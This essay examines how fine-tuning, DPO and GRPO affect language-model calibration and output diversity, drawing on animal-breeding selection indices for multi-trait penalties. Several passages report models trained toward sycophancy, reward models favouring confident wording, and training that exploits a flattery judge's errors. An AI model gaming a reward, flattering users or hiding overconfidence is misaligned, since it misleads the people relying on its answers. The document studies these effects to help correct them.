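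A model can have a perfect ECE even if its confidence doesn't show which answers are doubtful. Overall accuracy in the example is 72%, so a model that assigned 72% confidence to every answer would have an ECE of zero. A model that assigned 80%, 70% and 55% to the three groups would also have an ECE of zero, but its confidence would be far more useful. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), is 0.202 for the first model and 0.193 for the second, where lower is better.

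Another measure, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 if confidence is uninformative and 1 if every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. The AUC depends only on how the answers rank by confidence, so it stays the same if a model adds ten points to every confidence.

### Before and after tuning

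Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six base models with their tuned versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They ran each tuned model twice, once with the base model's plain prompt and once in the chat format, which marks who is speaking.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned, chat format | ECE, base | ECE, tuned, plain prompt | ECE, tuned, chat format |
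|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 69% | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 79% | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% | 73% | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% | 83% | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% | 58% | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% | 74% | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

All six models became more accurate but less well calibrated. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose by an average of 15.8 points, 13.1 from tuning and 2.7 from the chat format. The increase ranged from 5 points for the larger Llama to 36 for the smaller Gemma.

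If the tuned Qwen3 4B was overconfident at every level, an ECE of 0.24 and an accuracy of 73% imply an average confidence of about 97%. The base model's confidence can't have been above 72%. So confidence rose by at least 25 points while accuracy rose by 5. (The paper describes scoring all four options, but some of its figures are too large for that, so they probably describe the chosen answer.)

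The researchers also asked the models how confident they were in each question's four options, judged separately. The models answered with a percentage, in words from "very low" to "very high", or by saying whether the option was correct. The tuned models were less calibrated than the base models with all three methods. With percentages, average ECE rose from 0.39 to 0.61. These values are higher partly because three of every four options were wrong, so a model that gives every option high confidence does badly.

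#### Whose answer is it?

Tuned models are also more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models the same answers twice, once as something the model had said and once as part of the user's message. Confidence was 16 to 27 points higher for the model's own answers, depending on how the researchers asked. Only one of the four options can be correct, so confidence in them should add up to 100%. The totals were 198% to 315% for the model's own answers and 135% to 243% for the user's. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with a gap of 8 to 22 points.

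Sycophancy would produce the opposite bias. The researchers suggest that a model treats anything it said as if there had been a reason for it. In the MMLU test, however, the model had not chosen most of the answers, because the researchers presented each option in turn as its own. The wording also differed slightly, with "your answer" in one prompt and "the answer" in the other. Still, the bias suggests a simple remedy, which is to present a model's answer as the user's before asking for its confidence. On MMLU this lowered ECE by 10 to 26 points on average.

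### Is preference training responsible?

The comparison above covers all the training between the base model and the chatbot, including supervised fine-tuning and, in some models, reinforcement learning on checked answers. Studies that separate these stages have produced conflicting results on whether preference training damages calibration.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) follows Tulu 3 and a Mistral model through tuning and reports that DPO and later reinforcement learning multiplied confident errors by up to 13.7. But a count of confident errors doesn't measure calibration. A model that goes from 10 answers at 90% confidence, with one wrong, to 130 such answers, with 13 wrong, makes 13 times as many confident errors but is just as well calibrated.

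*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) offers a more direct comparison, training a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same data with either supervised fine-tuning or DPO. Supervised fine-tuning produced well-calibrated confidence, and DPO made calibration worse. But the rejected response in each DPO pair was a random wrong label or, for mathematics and trivia questions, an empty string, so the pairs didn't come from people's preferences.

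*TUR-DPO* (2026) found a small improvement in calibration instead. Average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.112 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.101 after ordinary DPO and 0.087 after a version of DPO that gives less weight to uncertain pairs. The confidence scores came partly from separate verifiers and judges, so this is weaker evidence about the model's own confidence.

In *Forward versus Backward* (2026), a model checking its own solutions flagged 67.8% of its errors before DPO and about 45% afterwards. This drop could have occurred without any decline in self-checking, because the trained models were also more accurate and may have stopped making the errors that were easiest to notice. For example, if a model flags 68 of its 100 errors and training removes 40 of those 68, it flags 28 of the remaining 60, or 47%, with no change in how well it judges any particular solution.

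### Why confidence can outrun accuracy

#### Rewards for sounding sure

Jixuan Leng and colleagues found that reward models often prefer confident responses whether or not they are correct, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report. The covariance rule shows what follows from that. A stated confidence c is a fixed property of the text, and so is correctness a (1 or 0), so under the exponential formula

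rate of change of (average confidence − accuracy) = Cov(c, r) − Cov(a, r)

where r is the reward. Overconfidence grows if reward is more strongly associated with confidence than with correctness, in terms of covariance.

Suppose a model answers a type of hard question correctly 60% of the time. It states 60% confidence in nine out of ten responses and 90% in the rest, regardless of whether its answer is right. A reward model scores the more confident wording one point higher. At λ = 2, the share of responses stating 90% confidence rises from 10% to 45%. Average confidence rises from 63% to 73.5%, accuracy stays at 60%, and ECE rises from 3 points to 13.5.

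The result would be different if the confident responses to a question were also more often right, because selection would then raise accuracy too. The formula covers only the average gap, and ECE can rise even when that gap stays at zero.

#### Concentration on the preferred answer

Jiancong Xiao and colleagues blame what they call preference collapse, in which a model gives nearly all its probability to the preferred answer and ignores alternatives that may be correct. DPO's objective makes this easy to see. Suppose judges prefer answer A to answer B 70% of the time, because A is right in 70% of such cases. The usual reward model turns this into a score difference of ln(0.7/0.3), and at the optimum the odds of A over B are

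starting odds × (0.7/0.3)^(1/τ)

If the model starts with even odds and τ is 1, it gives A a probability of 70%, which is perfectly calibrated. At τ = 0.05, the value in *Know When You're Wrong*, the odds in favor of A are about 23 million to 1, so the model is practically certain of an answer that is right 70% of the time. Real training stops well short of this optimum but pushes the model toward it. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't exaggerate the odds this way, because a model that imitates examples containing A 70% of the time does best by giving A a probability of 70%.

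#### Scoring that rewards guessing

Adam Kalai and colleagues (2025) point out that most benchmarks give zero points both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know". If a model has a 20% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.2 points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so guessing is always the better strategy. If a wrong answer lost one point, guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right was above 50%. Training on the first kind of score favours models that never decline to answer, even if nobody rewards confident wording.

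#### A test with a sycophantic reward

Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, tried to cause miscalibration by training an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model to be sycophantic. The reward was one point for agreeing with a wrong answer planted in the prompt, minus one point for contradicting it, and up to half a point more for words expressing certainty. After 750 steps of GRPO, the model's expected calibration error on 1,000 MMLU questions was 0.103, compared with 0.097 for the original model and 0.099 for a model fine-tuned on correct trivia answers. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.38 and 0.41).

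Despite the paper's title, the experiment found no collapse in calibration, though it doesn't rule one out. The original model corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts, so the training may have been too weak. The reward also targeted the model's words, while the test measured token probabilities on ordinary questions, so calibration would have suffered only if the effect had spread from the confidence the model expressed in words to its token probabilities.

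### When the reward is correctness

Right-or-wrong rewards in reinforcement learning don't favor confident wording. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train another eight-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, and measured both its token probabilities and its stated confidence. The table gives averages over five mathematics tests. "Excess confidence" measures miscalibration where confidence exceeds accuracy.

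| Confidence measure | Stage | Accuracy | ECE | Excess confidence | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Before | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.796 |
| Token probabilities | After GRPO | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
| Stated confidence | Before | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| Stated confidence | After GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

ECE fell in both cases, because accuracy rose. Ma and colleagues nevertheless conclude that GRPO damages calibration, since excess confidence in the token probabilities rose. On a test of competition problems, average confidence went from 0.88 to 0.98 during training. (By the paper's formula, excess confidence could never be larger than ECE, so the reported figure is probably an average over only the overconfident groups.)

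The paper also argues that accuracy and calibration inevitably conflict in an overconfident model. If confident responses are more often right, then favouring right responses also raises confidence. This is a correlated response in the breeders' sense, but the proof treats accuracy as a fixed target and leaves out that its rise narrows the gap. With a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, the exponential formula gives

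rise in accuracy = p(1 − p)

rise in confidence = p(1 − p) × (average confidence when right − average confidence when wrong)

per unit of λ, where p is the current accuracy. The difference in brackets can't exceed 1, so stated confidence can't rise faster than accuracy. The stated confidences in the table fit this, since their excess fell from 0.426 to 0.363. The limit doesn't apply to token probabilities, because training changes the probability of the same text.

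The AUC fell for both kinds of confidence. For stated confidence it ended close to 0.5, so after training, how sure the model said it was barely helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, observed the same loss of ranking in two Qwen mathematics models. They measured confidence by the average log-probability per token and compared right and wrong answers to the same question. This avoids a problem with ECE for long solutions, since an average probability per token of 98% doesn't mean the final answer has a 98% chance of being right. They also prove that GRPO's gradient pushes equally hard on every pair of right and wrong answers, including pairs the model already ranks correctly, so higher accuracy doesn't guarantee a better ranking. The evidence that the ranking got worse comes from their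 experiments, since the proof alone doesn't establish it.

### Training for calibration

Developers can add calibration to the reward, most simply by subtracting a penalty based on the Brier score. The reward is then highest when the answer is right and the stated confidence is accurate. In Ma and colleagues' comparison, a method of this kind reduced ECE to 0.139, but its accuracy was only 56.5%, which is 4 points below ordinary GRPO and 1 point below GRPO when the model also had to state its confidence.

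Their own method rewards the solution and the confidence statement separately, and each reward affects only the tokens in its part of the response. The solution earns a reward for being correct, and the confidence statement earns one for being close to a target, which is a weighted average of the whole group's accuracy and the correctness of that response. With equal weights, if six of eight solutions are right, the target is 87.5% for a right solution and 37.5% for a wrong one. ECE fell to 0.128, and accuracy was 60.8%, about the same as with ordinary GRPO.

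Wang, Lou and colleagues changed the weight of each pair instead. Their method gives a pair more weight when the wrong answer has higher confidence than the right one, and less when the ranking is already correct. In their larger model, a pair ranked wrongly by 1 nat per token gets about seven times the weight of a pair ranked correctly by the same margin. On AIME 2025, a set of competition problems, the smaller model's AUC was 0.78, compared with 0.63 under GRPO, and the larger model's was 0.79, compared with 0.54. Accuracy was similar or better.

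#### Preference pairs about confidence

DPO itself can train calibration if the preference pairs are about confidence. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained a Llama model to split long answers, such as biographies, into separate claims and give each a confidence score. They first tried a single reward for both correctness and calibration, but about 95% of the scores ended up above 0.9. They attribute this partly to correct claims becoming so common during training that high confidence was usually the safe choice.

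They then checked each claim against search results and had another language model correct the confidence scores without changing the claims. The corrected version became the preferred response in a DPO pair. Because both versions made the same claims, the pairs mainly selected for accurate confidence.

On biographies, the DPO stage lowered ECE from 0.438 to 0.195 and raised AUC from 0.618 to 0.688. On a set of general factual questions, AUC rose from 0.605 to 0.648, but ECE hardly changed (0.157 to 0.159). DPO therefore doesn't have to make a model overconfident, although it improved the ranking of answers by confidence more reliably than the match between confidence and accuracy.

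#### Correcting the numbers afterwards

Temperature scaling can also adjust token probabilities without retraining the model. It divides all the logits by one number, chosen using questions with known answers. With two options, dividing by 3.5 lowers a confidence of 97% to 73% and leaves the same option on top. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) develops a more elaborate correction and tests it on open models that it describes as notably overconfident, most of them trained with DPO.

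Sahoo used a correction that can also change the order of the options. It lowered the sycophantic model's ECE from 0.107 to 0.042, below the untrained model's 0.060 after the same correction. Such corrections help software that reads the probabilities, but they don't change the text the model generates for users.

### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

Current chatbots differ widely in how often they guess. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and refusals. The lowest rate was 4%, for two versions of Google's Gemini 4. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort answered 79% of the questions correctly, and its main score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones,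 was 67. It therefore got about 12% wrong out of the 21% it didn't get right, a hallucination rate of about 57%. No other model answered more questions correctly, so a high rate doesn't mean that a model knows little.

Heavily tuned models can evidently learn to decline to answer when unsure, and developers now have more reason to teach them to. The main score doesn't penalize refusals, so guessing raises the expected score only if the guess is more likely right than wrong. Since October 2026, avoiding wrong guesses has also counted for 5% of the company's overall index, and factual accuracy for 10% (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

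The hallucination rate measures a model's behaviour, not its stated confidence. A model that answered every question with 20% confidence and was right 20% of the time would be perfectly calibrated but have a hallucination rate of 100%. A model that refused every question would score 0%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third-lowest rate, at 8%.

The hallucination rate also doesn't measure how many false answers a user will see. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, gets 12 wrong and declines 8, while another answers 40 correctly, gets 24 wrong and declines 36. The first model gives half as many wrong answers but has the higher hallucination rate, 60% (12 of 20) compared with 40% (24 of 60), because the rate only counts questions the model didn't answer correctly.

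## Can training hold the other traits steady?

Adding calibration to the reward can keep a model's stated confidence accurate while its answers improve. Breeders handle unwanted side effects the same way, by scoring animals on several traits together.

### Selection indices

A dairy farmer who wants both high yields and fertile cows could select for yield for some generations and then for fertility, or could reject every cow below a minimum on either trait. The farmer could also score each cow by a weighted sum of her traits, called a selection index, and breed from the highest scorers. *The statistical theory of linear selection indices from phenotypic to genomic selection* (Cerón‐Rojas and Crossa, 2022) cites comparisons in which index selection produced a larger overall gain than either of the other methods.

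H. Fairfield Smith described the method for plants in 1936, and Lanoy Hazel developed it for livestock in 1943. The breeder first decides what one unit of each trait is worth, which gives a list of values, w. An animal's merit is the sum of its breeding values, each multiplied by its worth. Nobody can observe breeding values directly, so the index predicts merit from measurements:

index = b₁z₁ + b₂z₂ + …, where b = P⁻¹Gw

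P is the table of variances and covariances among the measured traits, P⁻¹ is its inverse, and G is the heritable part of P. If all variation were heritable, P and G would be identical and each trait's weight would equal its value.

The two traits in the earlier example have genetic variances of 1.0 and 0.5 and a covariance of −0.4. If both have a heritability of 0.5, the environment adds no covariance, and the breeder values a unit of each equally, the index weights are 0.35 and 0.24. Selection on this index still lowers the second trait by about 0.08 units for every unit the first gains, because the index maximizes total merit and the gain in the first trait is worth more than the loss in the second.

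*Combining genomic prediction and multi-trait indices through stochastic simulations* simulated 30 years of crop breeding and had a similar result. The breeders wanted plant height to stay fairly stable. Height ended at about 6.0 under the Smith–Hazel index and 3.1 under a simpler index, which improved grain quality less.

#### Holding one trait constant

In 1959 Oscar Kempthorne and Arne Nordskog added a condition: among all possible weights, choose those that best predict merit while leaving a given trait unchanged. The protected trait's row of G, multiplied by the weights and added up, must equal zero. If the breeding values u are known, the calculation is simpler. Satoh (2019), in *Evaluation criterion for response to selection with constraint*, gives the restricted values as

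u_R = [I − GC(C′GC)⁻¹C′]u

where C picks out the protected traits, C′ is C with its rows and columns exchanged, and I is the identity matrix. With the second trait protected, the formula reduces to one score per animal:

u₁ + 0.8u₂

The 0.8 is the covariance with its sign reversed, divided by the protected trait's variance (0.4/0.5). It is also the ratio of the two selection gradients that cancelled the side effect earlier, 0.4 and 0.5. With those gradients, the first trait changes by

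1.0 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.34

Holding the second trait steady therefore cuts the first trait's gain from 0.50 to 0.34, which is 68% of the original. In general, the fraction of the gain that remains is 1 − r², where r is the genetic correlation. Here r² is 0.4²/(1.0 × 0.5), or 0.32.

This comparison keeps the gradient on the first trait the same, so holding the second trait steady requires stronger selection overall. If a breeder knows the breeding values and keeps the same share of animals with or without that constraint, the constrained selection achieves √(1 − r²) of the unconstrained gain in the first trait, where r is the genetic correlation between the two traits.

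| Genetic correlation (either sign) | Gain left, same gradient | Gain left, same share of animals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 91% | 95% |
| 0.57 (the example) | 68% | 82% |
| 0.90 | 19% | 44% |
| 0.99 | 2% | 14% |

A breeder can easily hold one trait steady while selecting for another if the two are only moderately correlated. This becomes hard when the correlation is nearly perfect, because hardly any animals combine a high value of the target with an unchanged value of the other trait. At a correlation of exactly 1 or −1, no animals do, so selection cannot change the target alone.

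Holding one trait constant can also greatly reduce gains when the two traits tend to improve together, because it prevents welcome changes as well as unwelcome ones. In the simulations of *Optimum breeding strategies using genomic and phenotypic selection*, unrestricted indices gained 13.5% more merit than a restricted one when the traits were negatively correlated, and 112.2% more when they were positively correlated.

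All of this depends on knowing the covariances. Satoh reports a simulation in which breeders wanted two traits to change in the ratio −2 to 1. One standard method achieved −2.1 to 1 with correct estimates, but −3.3 to 1 and −1.5 to 1 with two different errors in the estimated genetic correlation. The values are also uncertain. Cerón‐Rojas and Crossa note that breeders have no general method for setting them and that they vary with time and place.

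### From index to reward

For language models, a reward that combines several traits is already a selection index. P and G are the same table for text, so the best weights are simply the values. Developers can add up several rewards, or subtract a penalty of c points for each unit of an unwanted trait z. With a penalty, the covariance rule becomes

dz̄/dλ = Cov(z, r) − c × Var(z)

The trait stops changing when c equals Cov(z, r)/Var(z), the slope from a regression of reward on the trait. A negative c is a bonus that keeps the trait from falling.

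In the four-response example, rewarding safety lowers originality. The covariance is −0.10 and the variance is 0.24, so the formula gives a bonus of 0.42 points for an original response.

| Selection strength λ | Bonus | Safe responses | Original responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | – | 50% | 40% |
| 1 | None | 73% | 31% |
| 1 | 0.42 | 70% | 40% |
| 5 | None | 99% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.42 | 99% | 67% |
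| 5 | 0.19 | 99% | 40% |

At λ = 1, the bonus works almost perfectly but lowers safety by three points. At λ = 5, it overshoots because few unsafe responses remain and originality no longer reduces reward much. Developers who want to hold a trait at a particular level can make that level a constraint and adjust the bonus during training. They must measure the trait repeatedly but do not need to predict its covariance.

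A developer who combines rewards must still decide how much each trait counts, as a breeder does. The combined score can also rise when one trait improves and another gets worse, so the decline is easy to miss. Song lists reward hacking among the risks of reducing several objectives to one score.

#### A stronger KL penalty

A larger KL coefficient τ reduces side effects without anyone having to measure them, but it also reduces the intended change. Doubling τ halves λ. For small changes, this halves the change in both traits in the two-trait example, from 0.50 and −0.20 to 0.25 and −0.10. Applying a gradient of 0.2 to the second trait instead would also halve the side effect, but the target trait would still gain 0.42.

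Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) also object, in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, that KL penalties don't distinguish between the properties of the starting model that should be preserved and those that shouldn't. The argument for using these penalties is that they also slow changes nobody thought to look for.

### Training that preserves variety

Output diversity needs a different kind of penalty because it is a property of a set of responses. Developers can instead reward a property of individual responses, such as rarity among the model's own responses. Dividing the reward for an outcome by its frequency does this for puzzles with countable solutions. Researchers have tried several other approaches for open-ended text.

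#### Choosing rare but good responses

In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) changed only how they picked the pairs for DPO. Ordinary DPO often contrasts the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. Their method, DivPO, chooses the rarest of a group of high-scoring responses and rejects the most common of a group of low-scoring ones. A threshold controls how far below the top score a chosen response can be.

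The first DivPO experiment prompted a Llama model with eight billion parameters for 10,000 random characters, each with a first name, a birthplace and a job. The original model named more than 10% of them Astrid. Averaged across names, places and jobs, the number of distinct values was 24% of the number of valid outputs. Online DPO, which keeps generating new pairs as the model changes, lowered this to 8.5%, while the online version of DivPO raised it to 54%. A reward model's quality scores hardly changed. However, all valid characters earned the same reward, so training for variety didn't require giving up quality.

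In a harder test, the models listed five keywords for a story with a given title. At one threshold, DivPO produced 74.6% more distinct words than DPO, with a 6.4% lower quality score. When the original Llama model turned the keywords into full paragraphs, the stories had only 15% more distinct words at the same threshold and scored 2% lower. A looser threshold gave 30% more distinct words and a 7% lower score.

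DivPO's effect also depended on how it defined "rare". Compared with the original model, it increased the number of distinct keywords by 35% when it measured rarity by the model's own probabilities, 16% when it used word frequencies, and only 2% when another language model judged rarity.

#### Changing the penalty

The KL penalty combines two quantities. One is the policy's entropy. The other is the cross-entropy, which is high when the policy produces text that the starting model considers unlikely. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give them separate weights:

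average reward + τ₁ × entropy − τ₂ × cross-entropy

If the weights are equal, this is the ordinary objective. Otherwise the optimal policy is proportional to

π₀^(τ₂/τ₁) × exp(r/τ₁)

If 80% of judges prefer answer A to answer B, and the starting policy finds them equally likely, then with both weights at 0.1 the optimal odds of A over B are about a million to one. Raising τ₁ to 0.2 lowers them to about a thousand to one. It also shrinks differences unrelated to reward. If two answers have equal rewards and starting odds of 4 to 1, the optimal odds become 2 to 1, whereas an ordinary KL penalty would keep them at 4 to 1. This raises the probability of good answers that the starting policy rarely gives, but also of unlikely nonsense.

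Putting extra weight on entropy is the useful change for preserving variety. Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty for the loss of variety, but this is misleading because without any penalty the best policy could give a single answer every time.

Researchers trained a Mistral model with seven billion parameters using their own method and compared the result with DPO at higher sampling temperatures. Their method gave a better trade-off on all nine pairings of three quality measures with three diversity measures. It was better on six of the nine when DPO was combined with more careful sampling rules. Quality fell at high settings, though most responses remained readable.

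Variety also helped on hard math problems when the model had many attempts. With 128 attempts at the hardest school problems, the new method beat ordinary DPO by 10% and higher-temperature DPO by 4%. Ordinary DPO was better on easy and medium problems and on the first attempt. On multiple-choice questions, settings slightly above the ordinary one improved both accuracy and calibration.

#### Holding entropy near its starting level

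Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, apply a penalty to probability itself. Their method, REPO, adjusts each token's advantage:

new advantage = advantage − c × (log π − average log π)

A good but unlikely token gets extra credit, and a bad but unlikely one gets a smaller penalty. Under the exponential formula, entropy stays constant if c equals the covariance between advantage and log π, divided by the variance of log π. This choice of c is the restricted index again, with log probability as the protected trait. In practice, REPO doubles c when entropy is below its initial level and halves it when entropy is above. Another method, ADAPO, adjusts the upper clipping limit instead.

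The researchers trained Qwen models on competition mathematics and on AppWorld, where a model completes tasks with software tools. Ordinary GRPO removed nearly 90% of the entropy. REPO and ADAPO kept it fairly steady and scored higher than the methods they modified. After learning one of the two tasks, REPO models also learned the other well, while GRPO models learned it poorly.

Preserving entropy can improve the target, at least where a program checks the answers and the model has to discover solutions. But some of the entropy loss came from a numerical error. Common training software rounds log probabilities to 16 bits, which makes good tokens reach the upper clipping limit too early. Removing this rounding and using a more precise number format made one algorithm's entropy rise instead of collapse. RLOO, which trains only on fresh samples, achieved the best AppWorld result with the more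 precise format and no explicit entropy control.

#### Protecting the choice of subject

Springer and colleagues separate what a response is about from how the model writes it. During pretraining, they put short tags, such as topic, location and characters, before each passage. During fine-tuning, the model learns to write a good response given the tags but isn't trained directly on the tags. When a user asks for a story, the model generates tags and then writes a story to match them.

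For the largest model, with 2.5 billion parameters, the average entropy of eight story attributes was 8.56 before fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 6.88 and the new method only to 8.30, preventing about 85% of the loss. Average accuracy on nine standard tests was practically the same, at 62.3% and 62.4%.

The approach requires developers to pretrain with tags. The variety also depends on the model generating tags before it writes a response. When the 2.5-billion-parameter model skipped this step, its entropy was only 7.01. The experiment used only supervised fine-tuning, and preference optimization might still change which tags the model generates, because it could favour responses about certain subjects. Masking the tags would not prevent this, since training on the responses would still alter shared parameters.

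### Asking for variety

Users can also get more variety without retraining the model. Zhang and colleagues, who estimated the typicality bias in human ratings, proposed verbalized sampling, in which the user asks the model for several answers with a probability for each, and software draws one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of requesting five jokes about coffee "and their corresponding probabilities".

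The idea relies on tuned models still knowing about answers that they rarely give, and there is some evidence that they do. *CogGym* (2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Pro with people in psychology experiments. When the model described in words how people's answers would be distributed, the median divergence from the real distribution was 0.11 on text tasks. Ten separate answers by the model had a divergence of 0.29. (Ten samples can't match a distribution exactly, which accounts for some of the difference.)

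Asking a model for answers with probabilities may add little to asking for a list. Liu and colleagues tested this with up to 200 answers to each open-ended question. The table uses the score from their comparison of 18 models, a count of distinct answers weighted by quality.

| Prompt | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Their own list prompt | 26.1% | 24.8% |
| The same, with probabilities | 23.8% | 19.6% |
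| List prompt in the style of verbalized sampling, without probabilities | 24.6% | 16.9% |
| The original verbalized sampling prompt | 25.5% | 17.5% |

Asking for probabilities improved results by a point at most and sometimes made them worse. Using newer models, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also found in *Gacha Decoding* that plain lists often did better than verbalized sampling. They suggest this was because they had tuned the number of answers per list and collected far more answers than earlier studies.

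Lists also have drawbacks. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a model picked at random for each question gave 13.7 distinct answers out of 50 when asked for one at a time and 27.8 when asked for all 50 together, but average quality fell from 4.9 to 3.7 on the reward model's scale. On another set of questions, the answers became about two thirds shorter.

Geng and colleagues' own method gets its randomness from outside the model. To write a story, the model first identifies the choices it has to make, such as the setting and the main character. It lists options for the first choice, a random number generator picks one, and the model lists options for the next choice based on that result. Across 128 chat responses from Claude Opus 4.8, the effective number of different responses was 10.6, counting only those that met a quality threshold. When the model picked from its own lists, the number was 5.3,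 because it favoured options near the middle.

Better instruction-following improved the results, even in models whose ordinary responses had become less varied. The method is slower because each response takes several rounds of planning.

A more direct repair is to copy some layers of the pretrained model back into the tuned one. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) reports that this recovered variety while keeping most answers correct, and that it worked in combination with verbalized sampling. Breeders do something similar when they cross a selected line with its original stock.

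### What a penalty can't protect

A penalty acts on a measurement of a trait, which may be wrong. Suppose developers penalize flattery using scores from a judge whose errors vary as much as flattery itself and are unrelated to both flattery and the original reward. Without a penalty, average flattery would rise by 0.2. The penalty that holds the average score constant is half as large as the one that would hold flattery constant, so flattery still rises by 0.1. The score doesn't change because the judge's average error falls by 0.1, as training now favours responses whose flattery the judge underestimates.

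More data won't remove this problem, because training selects for the judge's mistakes. Checking the trait with a different measure could reveal it.

A penalty can also disturb traits that nobody measures. In the breeding example, a third trait might be unrelated to the first but have a covariance of 0.3 with the second. Selection for the first trait alone would leave the third unchanged. If the breeder then added a gradient of 0.4 to protect the second trait, the third would rise by 0.12. The breeder could protect the third trait as well, but each added restriction can reduce the gain in the first.

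Changing the data can work better because it can remove the association. In Soubki and colleagues' arithmetic runs, making users' guesses less reliable was enough to stop models from copying them, without a penalty for copying.

Suppose developers in the four-response example first train the model on safe, original responses until response B has a probability of 30% and A has 20%. Safe and unsafe responses still have a 50% share each, but originality is now equally common in both groups. The covariance between safety and originality is therefore zero, so rewarding safety no longer reduces originality, and safety still improves by as much as before.

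New data help most when two traits are almost perfectly correlated. If a model never gives a warm answer that corrects the user, a penalty on inaccuracy can only make it less warm. Training can reinforce such answers once examples of them are added to the data.

More varied data can't remove a side effect that judges prefer. If people reward compliments, training on a wider range of responses will still favor compliments, so developers would have to change the judgments or penalize compliments. New examples can also introduce other side effects, as the experiments with warm rewrites showed.
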